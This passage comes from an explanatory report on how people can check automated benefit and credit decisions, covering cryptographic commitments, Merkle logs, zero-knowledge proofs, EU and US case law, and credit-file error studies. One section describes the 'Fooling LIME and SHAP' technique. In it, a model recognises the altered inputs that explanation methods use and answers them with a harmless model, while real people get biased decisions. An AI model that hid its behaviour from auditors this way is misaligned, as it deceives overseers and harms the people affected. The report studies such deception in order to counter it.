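Loan refusals are much harder to train on, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A lender could train on the loans it granted, but those borrowers differ from the people it turned away.

Fraud flags have a similar gap, because an agency investigates mainly the claims it has flagged. Suppose it stops 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly, and treats every unchallenged decision as correct. With a clear notice, 60 of those 100 people appeal and win. With a vaguer but more authoritative notice, only 20 do. The agency would record an error rate of 6% for the clear notice and 2% for the vague one, so training on these records would favour the vague notice even though more mistakes went undetected. This is the same fault as rewarding approval, because the claimant's silence is counted as approval.

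Although the rewards in debate training come from a judge, the DeepMind researchers needed an answer key to show that the training worked, because they had to compare the judge's verdicts with the correct answers. They consider using debate training where no such key exists the most important open question, and expect judges to find it harder there to tell a sound argument from a persuasive one. If a model were trained this way to defend fraud flags, rising rewards alone wouldn't show whether it was finding better evidence or only persuading the judge more often.

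Training also improves results only on average. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers have mainly used prover-verifier games to shape a model's outputs in advance. They contrast this with a 2025 method by Amit and others, in which a fixed verifier queries the trained model about each answer as the model gives it, and must be sound against any prover. A claimant needs this second kind of check on their own decision. For the income finding, a simple program could recompute the total from payments the claimant has confirmed. It would catch the error regardless of how the agency had trained the model that wrote the notice.

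## Technical demonstrations: tamper-evident records and machine-checked proofs

Recomputing the claimant's income from confirmed payments can show that the figure in the notice is wrong, but it can't show that the agency's software used that figure or that the fraud model reached its score of 0.73 in the way the agency describes. An organisation that wanted to avoid appeals could explain one model and use another, and few people reading the explanation would notice.

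### A biased model with an innocent explanation

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that hide how they decide. Like LIME, a method called SHAP tests a model on altered versions of a person's file. It replaces some of the facts with typical values and divides the credit for the result among the facts. The altered files often look unlike any real person's, so software can learn to recognise them. Slack and colleagues' models use this in a two-part rule:

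result = the biased model's answer, if the file looks real

result = a harmless model's answer, otherwise

Real people get the biased decision, while the explanation describes mostly the harmless model.

One test used the records of 6,172 defendants in Florida. The biased part decided on race alone, and the harmless part used an invented fact unrelated to race. LIME ranked the invented fact first for every defendant in the test set, and SHAP did so for 84% of them. In one defendant's explanation, the weight on race went from −0.42 to 0. Slack and colleagues also used data on 1,000 German loan applicants, which Freiesleben and colleagues later used too. The biased part decided on sex alone, but 91% of LIME's explanations and 85% of SHAP's pointed to the size of loan payments relative to income.

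The disguise was less reliable against SHAP. The models built to fool LIME always gave real people the biased decision, but those built to fool SHAP did so only 75% to 91% of the time.

Researchers have since proposed defences, such as *SHLIME* (2025), but none works in every case. Fairwashing means manipulating explanations to make a model look fairer than it is. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that this remains possible even when outsiders can see all the model's predictions, as long as they rely on explanations and don't inspect the model itself. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out that even without tampering, a provider can choose whichever valid explanation suits it.

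This kind of deception is harder with a what-if query, because a file with the claimant's true income of 1,750 looks like a real person's. The agency could still answer the query with a different model from the one that made the decision, but cryptography can prevent that.

### Sealing the model and the record

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) brought these cryptographic tools to public decisions so that agencies could show that they applied the same rule to everyone, even when they had good reason to keep the rule secret. For example, a tax authority that published the signs of evasion it looks for would teach evaders what to avoid.

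Their basic tool is the commitment, which they compare to a document in a sealed envelope. The agency can make one with a hash function, a program that turns a file of any size into a short string, often 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that give the same string. Changing 2,150 to 1,750 in the claimant's record would therefore produce a different string.

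The agency would hash its fraud model before any claims arrived and publish the resulting string somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper. When it decided a case, it would hash the claimant's record and print that string in the notice. If the case reached a tribunal, the agency would have to produce a model and a record that match the strings. It couldn't substitute a newer model or remove the second 400 from the record.

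A plain hash can give away a simple secret. If a file contained only an income in whole pounds below 10,000, anyone could hash all 10,000 possibilities and see which one matched. The agency therefore adds a long random number before hashing:

commitment = hash(random number, file)

Only people who receive the random number can open the commitment. The agency might refuse to release the number, or might have committed to a meaningless file. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could then punish the agency and assume that the missing file would have counted against it. A commitment shows that the agency had this model and this record, but not that it used them to reach the decision.

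### A log that reveals tampering

An ordinary audit trail is a computer file, and Kroll and colleagues warn that someone can rewrite it to describe events that never happened. The agency could publish a commitment to every entry, but that would mean publishing millions of strings. A Merkle tree combines them into one:

1. The agency hashes each record, including a random number in each.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves half as many.
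3. It repeats this until one hash is left, called the root.
4. It signs the root with a digital signature, so that it can't later deny having issued it, and publishes it.

Suppose the log holds four records, A, B, C and D, and the claimant's is C. The agency sends the claimant the hash of D and the joint hash of A and B. The claimant's software hashes C, joins the result with the hash of D and hashes again, then does the same with the joint hash of A and B. If the result equals the published root, C is in the log exactly as the claimant has it. Four records take two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more:

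hashes in the proof = log₂(number of records)

For 1,048,576 records, the proof is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

The log is append-only if the agency can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without detection. Each time it publishes a new root, it supplies a similar short proof that the new log begins with the entire old log. The agency could still show one root to claimants and another to auditors, so outsiders have to compare the roots they receive.

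In the housing case, the agency couldn't delete either entry for the 400 without detection once the claimant complained. But a log contains only the events that someone entered in it. If every notice had to come with its 20 hashes, software could detect a decision missing from the log, but not an unrecorded conversation that influenced the decision.

### Proving a result without showing the model

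Kroll and colleagues describe an agency that makes sealed commitments to its decision rule, the facts of a case and the outcome. The agency then uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that applying the rule to those facts gives that outcome, without revealing any of them. The proof is complete and sound in the sense used for other proof systems, except for a negligible chance of error.

Many of these proofs rely on a method called sumcheck, which lets someone check a very long sum in a few steps. The income total is a small example. Place the three recorded payments and a zero at the corners of a square, with 1,350 at (0,0), 400 at (0,1), 400 at (1,0) and 0 at (1,1). This formula gives the right amount at each corner:

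h(x, y) = 1,350 − 950x − 950y + 550xy

The agency claims that the corners add up to 2,150, and the check goes as follows:

1. The agency adds h(x, 0) and h(x, 1) and sends the result, 1,750 − 1,350x. This equals 1,750 at x = 0 and 400 at x = 1, and the checker confirms that these add up to 2,150.
2. The checker picks a random value for x, say 3. The agency's formula gives −2,300.
3. The agency sends h(3, y), which is −1,500 + 700y. This equals −1,500 at y = 0 and −800 at y = 1, and the checker confirms that these add up to −2,300.
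4. The checker picks a random value for y, say 5. The formula gives 2,000. The agency then has to prove, from its commitment to the payments, that h(3, 5) really is 2,000.

If the agency claimed a false total, it would have to send a wrong formula in step 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and real systems choose x at random from billions of numbers or more, so x will almost certainly give a value that doesn't match h. The agency would then need another wrong formula to hide the mismatch, and would fail at step 4. A sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. Zero-knowledge versions add random numbers to mask the values the checker sees.

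### Proofs for credit models

Cryptographic proofs are more useful for models that an organisation won't disclose, such as the fraud model or a lender's credit model, than for sums a claimant can check by hand, such as the total of three payments. In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) built a system in which a bank proves that it ran LIME correctly on the same committed model that made the decision. The customer contributes to the random numbers that determine the altered files LIME uses, so the bank can't pick files that suit it. Kroll and colleagues had proposed a similar precaution for lotteries, where an operator could otherwise rerun the draw until a favoured person won.

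The proof also uses a certificate to avoid repeating LIME's search for the best-fitting formula. ExpProof checks a lower limit on the error of any such formula, and confirms that the error of LIME's formula is close to that limit.

Yadav and colleagues tested small neural networks and small sets of decision trees on three data sets, two of them about credit. For the networks, a 10.4 KB proof covering 300 altered files took 1.17 minutes to produce and 0.11 seconds to check. A variant that first looks for a nearby file with the opposite decision took 4.85 minutes to prove.

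ExpProof prevents the bank from using one model for decisions and another for explanations. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the bank could still train a single model to make biased decisions and produce innocent explanations. Ruling that out would take a proof of how the bank trained the model. *ZKBoost* (2026) gives the first such proof for XGBoost, a type of model built from many decision trees and suited to credit and fraud prediction. Its current version is interactive and doesn't let the general public check the result. Freiesleben and colleagues also showed that even a correct LIME explanation can point to an error that affects somebody else.

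The housing claimant would gain more from a what-if query with a proven answer. The agency could prove that its committed fraud model gives 0.64 when the income is 1,750, which would address Stewart's concern that organisations might make the test version behave better than the live one. This proof should also take less computation than one covering ExpProof's 300 altered files, because the model runs only once. Kroll and colleagues suggest a similar proof that a credit score would have been the same if the person's gender were reversed.

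Organisations can also prove facts about groups. *ZK-SR117* (2026) uses 409,905 real mortgage applications and a credit model with four inputs to test a way for a bank to prove its fair-lending statistics. Such a proof might reassure a regulator, but it can't show whether the bank was wrong about a particular applicant.

### Proofs for language models

Language models are far larger, and proving their output has been very slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds to prove each token (a word or part of a word) from a model with 7 billion parameters. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) timed another system on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Generating 64 tokens took less than a tenth of a second, and proving them took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long. Splitting the proof into parts and working on them in parallel made proving up to 6.84 times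 faster.

Costs have since fallen sharply. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds, or about 0.02 seconds per token, on a single graphics processor for 6.4 cents. These figures are only loosely comparable with those for earlier systems, partly because Sable's proof is not zero-knowledge. It reveals information about the model's internal values, so Solberg recommends it for public models and for checkers such as auditors.

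Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that does hide the model. For a model with 400.7 billion parameters, it handles about 111 tokens a second on one graphics processor and produces a proof of about 18.8 MB per request. By default, each proof covers only the next token after a given text. That might be enough for a one-word answer such as "eligible", but not for a whole letter.

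| What the proof covers | Time to prove | Size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME explanation of a small neural network (Yadav and colleagues) | 1.17 minutes | 10.4 KB | 0.11 seconds |
| Language model with 7 billion parameters, using zkLLM, a system from 2024 | 388 seconds | 183 KB | 2.36 seconds |
| Language model with 32 billion parameters, 4,096 tokens (Solberg) | 92.5 seconds | 134.8 MiB | 19 seconds |

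The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which proposes a check that requires less computation. The provider commits to all the model's intermediate values in a Merkle tree, then reveals only those along a path through the network. Checking takes about 12 milliseconds, but a single check could miss a change elsewhere in the network.

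These proofs also require calculations that can be reproduced exactly, but language models normally use rounded decimal arithmetic, which can give slightly different results on different machines. Solberg therefore converts the model to whole-number arithmetic, and the converted version picks the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. The proof covers only the converted model, so an agency would have to test that version for accuracy and use it to make its decisions.

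*Beyond Training* (September 2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered zero-knowledge proofs, and judged the overhead far too high for commercial use. Solberg's figures, published two months later, make overhead a weaker excuse for not offering proofs when a decision could stop someone's income.

### Hardware attestation

Some processors can produce signed evidence of which software they run. The processor loads a program into a protected area, hashes it, and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Anyone can compare the signed hash with the one the agency published for its model. This adds much less delay than a zero-knowledge proof, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that people have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the design of the protected area. Anyone who extracted a chip's key could sign false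 statements that look genuine.

### A correct proof about a false income

| Tool | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The agency had this model and record by a certain date and hasn't changed them since | Whether it used them |
| Merkle log | This entry is in the log and nobody has altered it | Whether the entry is true, and what nobody logged |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed model gives this result on the committed record | Whether the record, the rule and the prediction are right |
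| Hardware attestation | A genuine chip ran this program, if the hardware is sound | Whether the record, the rule and the prediction are right |

A valid proof that the model used an income of 2,150 does not show that this figure is correct. Even with all four tools, the agency could still count the 400 twice, apply last year's limit and flag an innocent person for fraud. The claimant could hold the agency to its account of what it did, but would still need the payment list and a bank statement to show that the agency was wrong.

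Better evidence at the source would help catch some false inputs. A bank could sign each payment with a unique reference number, and the agency could prove that it counted no reference twice in its total. That would catch the duplicate if both data feeds kept the bank's reference. The agency still could not learn from a signature that the nephew had moved in.

### Computer-checked mathematics

Machine-checked proofs work best in mathematics, where there are no such facts to get wrong. In the programming language Lean, an author writes both a theorem and its proof as code, and the software checks every step. The checking depends on a small trusted core, and other programs can check the same proof independently (de Moura, *Lean*, 2026). A reader can therefore accept a proof without following it, which matters because no researcher can check every result personally (Simons Foundation, *From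 Trust to Verification*, 2026).

AI systems now produce machine-checked proofs in large numbers. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced new results from an unreleased model. According to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the results came in 722 papers, about 45% of which included Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

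A reader still has to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one in the paper. Xena gives the example of an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. The statement is false, though it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept it as well formed, but nobody could prove it, so the author would discover the mistake.

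A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more likely to go unnoticed, because the proof checker will accept its proof. In about 38 of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code never states the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily assume that the proof of the conjecture itself had been checked.

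Even reading a theorem's statement can be hard. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the most unusual groups. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

An agency could use the same approach to prove that its benefit software follows a written specification for every possible claimant. Kroll and colleagues recommend this kind of verification but warn that it doesn't show whether the specification is correct or lawful. If the specification is "Add up all entries in the payment record," a program that counts the 400 twice meets it. "Add up all payments the claimant received, counting each one once" is closer to the law's meaning, but the software would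 then need a way to tell a duplicate entry from a second payment of the same amount. Someone who knows benefit law has to read the specification with cases like this in mind, but only once for each version of the rules, and every claimant benefits.

### Who runs the check

Even an expert may lack the equipment to run a check. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory on the 13 million lines of code. The author declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory.

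The checks for a benefit decision can be much smaller. A phone could easily verify the 20 hashes from a Merkle log, and could also handle a proof the size of ExpProof's. A 134.8 MiB proof of a language model's output is better left to an auditor. The claimant could scan a code on the notice with an app from a welfare charity or an ombudsman. The agency shouldn't supply the app, because it could make its own app display "verified" whatever the result.

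Kroll and colleagues also describe a trusted body that checks proofs on other people's behalf. It could check every decision, not just the disputed ones. Checking 100,000 proofs at 0.11 seconds each would take about three hours. The claimant would have to trust that body, but other organisations could repeat the check if the agency published the proofs.

The wording of the result matters as much as who produces it. The word "verified" alone could mislead claimants as easily as a green tick, so a safer message would be: "We checked that the agency's software calculated 2,150 from the payments listed below. We did not check the payments. Did you receive each one?"

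## Court cases and legal rights to evidence

A claimant can check only what the agency hands over, whether that is a list of payments or a cryptographic proof. An organisation that may have made a mistake has little reason to volunteer evidence, so claimants depend largely on what the law requires it to disclose.

### A good score and a refusal

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, arose from a mobile phone contract costing 10 euros a month. An operator refused to give or renew the contract to a customer known as CK because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. D&B challenged the order in court, arguing that its method was a trade secret and that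 it had already told her enough. It lost in October 2019, and that ruling became final.

D&B had told CK her score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It told her nothing more after the ruling against it. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that ruling, nevertheless decided that the company had complied, so CK took the city to court.

Equal weighting does little to explain a score, because it is compatible with almost any result. Suppose a score is the equally weighted average of three factors, each worth 0 to 100. Values of 90, 85 and 80 give a score of 85, while values of 30, 25 and 20 give a score of 25. CK did not know what value D&B had assigned her for each factor.

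The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought D&B should provide at least:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the formula behind the score
- the value it gave her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data get the same value, such as a range of ages

The expert also wanted D&B to supply a list of scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score. This comes close to a certificate, because CK, or someone helping her, could have recomputed her score from the four items, and the other scores would have helped to show whether D&B used that rule.

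The court saw clear indications that D&B's information was false. The score the company had disclosed showed very good credit standing, but according to the profile actually used, CK could not pay 10 euros a month. The court therefore asked the Court of Justice whether people are entitled to enough information to check whether an explanation is accurate.

### What the Court requires

The case concerned the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. When an organisation makes such a decision under a contract or with the person's consent, the person can give their own view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Article 15 entitles people to the data an organisation holds about them and, for these automated decisions, to "meaningful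 information about the logic involved".

According to the Court of Justice, the main purpose of this information is to let people use their rights under Article 22. The organisation must therefore explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to get the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must show which of the person's data the organisation used. These requirements apply even if the system is complicated. D&B must explain how it arrived at the profile that lost CK her contract, even if another calculation gave her a better score.

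Handing over an algorithm or a detailed description of every step doesn't satisfy this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. An agency therefore couldn't just send a claimant its source code or a complete audit trail. But the Court objected only to the "mere communication" of a complex formula. Its reasoning doesn't prevent an organisation from adding the formula to a plain explanation, and a simple points table might serve as both formula and explanation.

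However, the Court did not adopt the expert's list. CK has a right to an explanation she can follow, but no clear right to everything she would need to recompute her score.

The Court suggested that one good enough explanation might be to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. D&B might write, for example, "If you had lived at your address for five years instead of one, your score would have been acceptable." This is a counterfactual explanation, so it could leave an error in CK's record hidden. She also couldn't test whether the sentence was true, because the Court did not give her a right to make what-if queries.

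The Court treated the accuracy of the data as a separate matter. Article 15 gives people access to their personal data so that they can check that it is correct. This includes data that the organisation generated itself, such as CK's credit profile. For many people this access will be more useful than the explanation. If the GDPR applied to the housing agency, the claimant could ask for a copy of the payment records and see the 400 listed twice.

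The Vienna court also asked about checking the explanation itself. The Court answered this together with the question of what an organisation must explain, and never said that the person must be able to verify the explanation. In proof-system terms, the judgment does more for completeness than for soundness. CK could tell that something was wrong because a good score didn't fit with a refusal. If D&B had sent her a false explanation that was consistent with the refusal, she would have had much less evidence of a problem.

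### Who decides what is a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if it would reveal the organisation's or someone else's trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion because the competing interests must be weighed in each case. An organisation that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's personal data, which would include the expert's list of scores. The person may get only part of the information, but secrecy cannot justify refusing all of it.

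This takes the decision away from the organisation, which has an interest in the answer. But the Vienna court had also asked whether the authority could check that D&B's account was true, and the Court's answer covers only how much CK may see. Data protection authorities have a general power to obtain any information they need for their work, so they could investigate a suspicious score. If the company had published a commitment to its model, as Kroll and colleagues proposed, the authorities could confirm that it had given them the right model.

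CK's dispute was over a contract worth 120 euros a year, and she got this judgment more than five years after winning a final ruling in Austria. Someone weighing the time and expense of a check against their own likely gain would have given up much sooner. Most of the benefit goes to other people, who can now rely on the judgment without going through such a long case themselves.

### The count of 168 cases

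Stewart looked for a broader pattern in 168 lawsuits, complaints and regulatory actions from 2012 to 2025, in areas including jobs, housing, credit, benefits and policing. He recorded full access to evidence if the people challenging a system obtained its inputs, its outputs and either its logic or comparable cases. He recorded partial access if they had only outputs, or could infer a pattern from aggregate data. He counted a challenge as successful if it led to a judgment or injunction in the challengers' favour, a formal finding by a regulator, or a settlement of at least $50,000.

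| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Unresolved | Success rate, resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| Full or partial | 101 | 8 | 31 | 93% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

Stewart interprets these results as two gates, a procedural one that determines whether people get evidence and a doctrinal one that determines whether the law recognises their claim. This would explain why cases with full access succeeded less often than cases with partial access. All six failed cases with full access were against online platforms whose algorithms the plaintiffs had examined in detail. Stewart attributes their defeat to Section 230, a US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

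Stewart cites *State v. Loomis* (2016) as an example of a case stopped by a procedural barrier. A Wisconsin court had sentenced Loomis with the help of a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial tool. Loomis could not see how COMPAS weighted its inputs or compare his treatment with that of similar defendants. According to Stewart, the state's supreme court acknowledged that this opacity was a significant problem but still allowed the use of the score.

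His contrasting example is *EEOC v. iTutorGroup* (2023), in which the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law sued a tutoring company, which settled for $365,000. The agency could examine results across many applicants, and these showed that the hiring software was filtering out older people. A single applicant would have seen only their own rejection. The case therefore differs from Loomis both in the evidence available and in who challenged the software, a federal agency rather than an individual defendant.

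Stewart also tested whether good explanations helped. Among cases with access to evidence, 94% succeeded when the organisation had explained its decision in detail, 92% when it had explained it in general terms and 94% when it had given no explanation. All four cases with a detailed explanation but no evidence failed. This fits his argument that evidence matters more than explanations, but the test is weak because explanations had little room to improve a success rate already above 90%, and four cases are very few.

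### Why the gap may not be an effect of evidence

Stewart warns that the difference between 93% and 9% almost certainly reflects selection effects. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, so many people without evidence never reach court. Others get the evidence, find nothing wrong and drop the case. Judges may also be more likely to order disclosure when a claim already looks strong.

Suppose there are 100 strong cases, which all succeed, and 100 weak ones, which all fail, whatever evidence people obtain. If judges grant access to evidence in 90 of the strong cases and 10 of the weak ones, the success rate is 90% with access and 10% without it. These rates are close to Stewart's, even though access made no difference to any case in this example.

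In some of the cases on Stewart's list, people were suing for access itself, so winning was nearly the same as obtaining evidence. These include three linked Dutch cases in which Uber and Ola drivers sought information under the GDPR. He records CK's case as a success with full access, but when the Court of Justice ruled, D&B had still not added to what it had told her before 2019. Other cases on the list have little to do with decisions about individuals, such as a US government action against a company for exaggerating what its AI weapon detector could do.

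Stewart coded every case himself. When he recoded 50 of them two weeks later, his judgements of access matched his earlier ones in 94% of cases, and his judgements of outcome matched in 96%. That shows he was consistent, but another person might have classified the cases differently. For instance, Loomis knew his score, which someone else might have counted as partial access.

The paper's list of individual cases also differs from its summary table. The list gives 94 successes in 101 resolved cases with access and 1 in 14 without. It classifies three failures, involving Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn, as cases without access, although Stewart discusses them as cases with access. Corrections of this size would still leave a large gap in success rates, with the list's figures giving 93% with access and 7% without. The unresolved cases could matter more, because 17 of the 28 cases without access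 had not yet ended.

### Evidence that arrives late

Two other figures are harder to reconcile. Stewart finds that people obtained some evidence in 140 of the 168 cases, but he also names lack of access to evidence as the main obstacle in 126. Only 28 cases had no access, so people must have had some access in at least 98 of those 126. At least ten of the 126 must have had full access, because only 88 cases had partial access.

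The most likely explanation is that the two counts describe different stages. People may have had no evidence when they received the decision and obtained it later through a lawsuit or an investigation. In *Louis v. SafeRent* (2024), for example, a rejected tenant got access to a screening algorithm only through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. Stewart doesn't give this explanation himself.

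If it is, the cases suggest that courts and regulators often get the evidence, but only for people who can bring a case to them. Government agencies had access in all 34 of their resolved cases. People with a private lawyer or no lawyer had access in 23 out of 32, and these were people who had managed to start a case. This supports Stewart's proposal to provide evidence before anyone has to sue, whether or not having evidence causes people to win.

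### What the law gives an affected person

| Right | Reasons | Data | Record of the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15 | Yes, for solely automated decisions | Yes, including scores the organisation generated | No |
| GDPR Article 22 | No, but a right to human review and to contest | No | No |
| EU AI Act Article 86 | Yes, where it applies | No | No |
| US adverse-action notice | Yes, the main factors | No | No |
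| US credit file and disputes | No | Yes, the credit bureau's file | No |

The GDPR entries describe the law as the Court of Justice applied it in February 2025. Article 15 gives an affected person more than any other right in the table. The claimant could use the data to find a false payment and the explanation to learn that the agency had applied last year's limit. But the organisation doesn't have to send a copy of the data until somebody asks, and Stewart cites an estimate of only two to five requests a year for every 1,000 people whose data an organisation holds. An agency could avoid this by enclosing the payment list with every refusal.

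The right to an explanation also depends on the decision being solely automated, so an organisation can try to avoid the duty by having an employee sign off each refusal. In an earlier case, *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court closed part of this loophole by treating an automated credit score as a decision in its own right. Otherwise, the scoring company could deny making any decision, and the lender could say that a person made it. Agencies that decide on public benefits often act under a specific law, and the right to human review then depends on the safeguards in that law.

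### Whether Article 86 applies yet

The EU's AI Act covers some of the decisions that the GDPR doesn't. Under Article 86, a person can ask for an explanation when an organisation bases a harmful decision on a high-risk AI system's output, even if an employee made the final decision. The organisation must explain the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision, but it doesn't have to supply the data or a record of what the system did. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

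The Act's list of high-risk systems, in Annex III, includes those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits, and those used for credit scoring, recruitment, and pricing life and health insurance. The housing agency's fraud model could be covered if the agency uses it to decide who keeps a benefit. The income check probably isn't, because the Act defines AI as a system that infers how to produce its outputs, and software that adds up payments and compares the total with a limit does not obviously do that. The claimant might then get an explanation of the fraud score but not of the double-counted 400.

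Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 27 July, an amending law known as the AI Omnibus came into force. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that, for the systems in Annex III, the law postponed the rules on classifying high-risk systems and most of the duties attached to them until 2 December 2027. The European Union said this was because technical standards and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities.

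The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. The amended text, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves Article 86's wording unchanged and doesn't include it among the exceptions to the general starting date. Article 86 has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* warns against assuming that every deadline has moved.

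The right in Article 86 of the EU AI Act may not yet help anyone in practice. It depends on a system being high-risk, and the article that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027. An affected person could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that legislators could have said so if they wanted to postpone it. The organisation using the system could still argue that it is exempt. For high-risk systems that came into use before December 2027, which include every one in use now, the amended Act binds the organisations using them only if the design changes significantly after that date. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, a law firm's summary of what took effect that day, lists transparency rules and the start of enforcement but not Article 86.

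The organisation's argument seems stronger for now, and the exemption for existing systems could last well beyond 2027. It covers later copies of the same model, so a bank might install a credit-scoring system in 2029 and still be exempt if the supplier first sold it in 2026 and hadn't significantly changed the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Until then, someone whose benefit has stopped has a stronger legal basis for a request under the GDPR.

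### Credit notices and disputes in the United States

US credit law, as Stewart described it in early 2026, requires a lender that refuses an application to tell the applicant the specific factors behind the refusal. The applicant doesn't have to request this adverse-action notice, which is an advantage over the European rights. But the notice contains only reasons, such as "high debt-to-income ratio", without the figures behind them.

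Consumers have a right to see the file that a credit bureau keeps on them and to dispute what is in it. Suppose a lender calculates that an applicant spends 1,650 of a monthly income of 3,000 on debts, a ratio of 55%. That total includes 450 for a loan that the applicant has already paid off but that is still in the credit file. Without it, the ratio would be 40%. The applicant can spot the old loan at once and ask the bureau to remove it.

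But correcting the file doesn't reverse the refusal. The applicant has no right to find out whether the lender would have approved the loan at 40%, and has to apply again or persuade the lender to reconsider. Credit files also don't usually show income, so a mistake in the 3,000 could go unnoticed. Disputes can also fail at the bureau. Stewart's list includes a federal case alleging that Experian, one of the largest bureaus, carried out sham investigations of disputes.

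Except in credit decisions, people in the US often have to sue before they can see any evidence. Anti-discrimination laws let rejected job applicants and tenants bring a claim, but Stewart points out that they must usually prove it through discovery, which can take months or years and in effect requires a lawyer.

Discovery and official investigations are also the main ways to get a record of the process. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, but that duty has been postponed, and Article 86 gives affected people no right to see the logs. A claimant who wanted to confirm which version of the fraud model produced the 0.73 would probably have to persuade a regulator or a judge to find out.

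## Errors, appeals and interviews from systems in use

Americans have a right to see their credit files, which makes credit reporting a long-running test of raw-evidence disclosure. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, reported on what people find when they check their files. Mithal, an FTC official, described the study to a Senate subcommittee in 2013.

### Errors in credit files

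The researchers asked 1,001 randomly selected people to go through their credit reports from the three national bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. A study associate trained to review such reports helped each person look for errors serious enough to affect their credit standing. The researchers encouraged anyone who found one to dispute it with the bureau in the usual way. They then obtained the reports again and counted an error as confirmed if the bureau had changed something.

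| Result | People | Share of all participants |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed a potentially serious error | 262 | 26% |
| Got at least one change to a report | 206 | 21% |
| Had a change in their credit score | 129 | 13% |
| Moved into a lower-risk group for lenders | about 50 | 5% |

Most of the confirmed errors were wrong details about accounts, such as a balance or a late payment, or about overdue debts passed to collectors. People can often check such entries from memory or an old statement. The effects were usually modest. About one person in 250 saw their score change by more than 100 points, according to the FTC. But Mithal told the subcommittee that the error had probably made credit more expensive for one person in 20.

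The study shows that ordinary people can find errors in raw evidence with help, but not how much the help mattered, because no group read the reports without it. The test for a confirmed error was also loose, since a bureau might change a correct entry or refuse to change an incorrect one.

After going through their credit files with a trained helper, 26% of people disputed something. Far fewer do so unprompted. PR Newswire's *FTC Report Confirms Credit Reports Are Accurate*, an industry press release, cites a 2012 finding that only 1.3% to 3.9% of consumers file a dispute. The two figures may cover different periods, but the gap between them makes a low dispute rate weak evidence of accuracy.

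Errors can be just as obvious in other kinds of records. Mithal described an FTC case against HireRight, which screens job applicants. The FTC alleged that a HireRight report sometimes listed the same criminal offence several times, and in numerous cases included the records of the wrong person. An applicant who saw the report would notice either mistake at once, but an employer might have no reason to suspect one.

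### What happens after a dispute

Finding an error doesn't correct it. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates the credit bureaus, set out how Equifax handled about 765,000 disputes a month. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025), a typical dispute about a debt went through these steps:

1. The person described the problem. Online, they had to choose from a short menu that covered less than a quarter of the codes Equifax used internally.
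2. Equifax sent the company that had supplied the entry one or two numeric codes, sometimes with a line of text, and any documents the person had provided.
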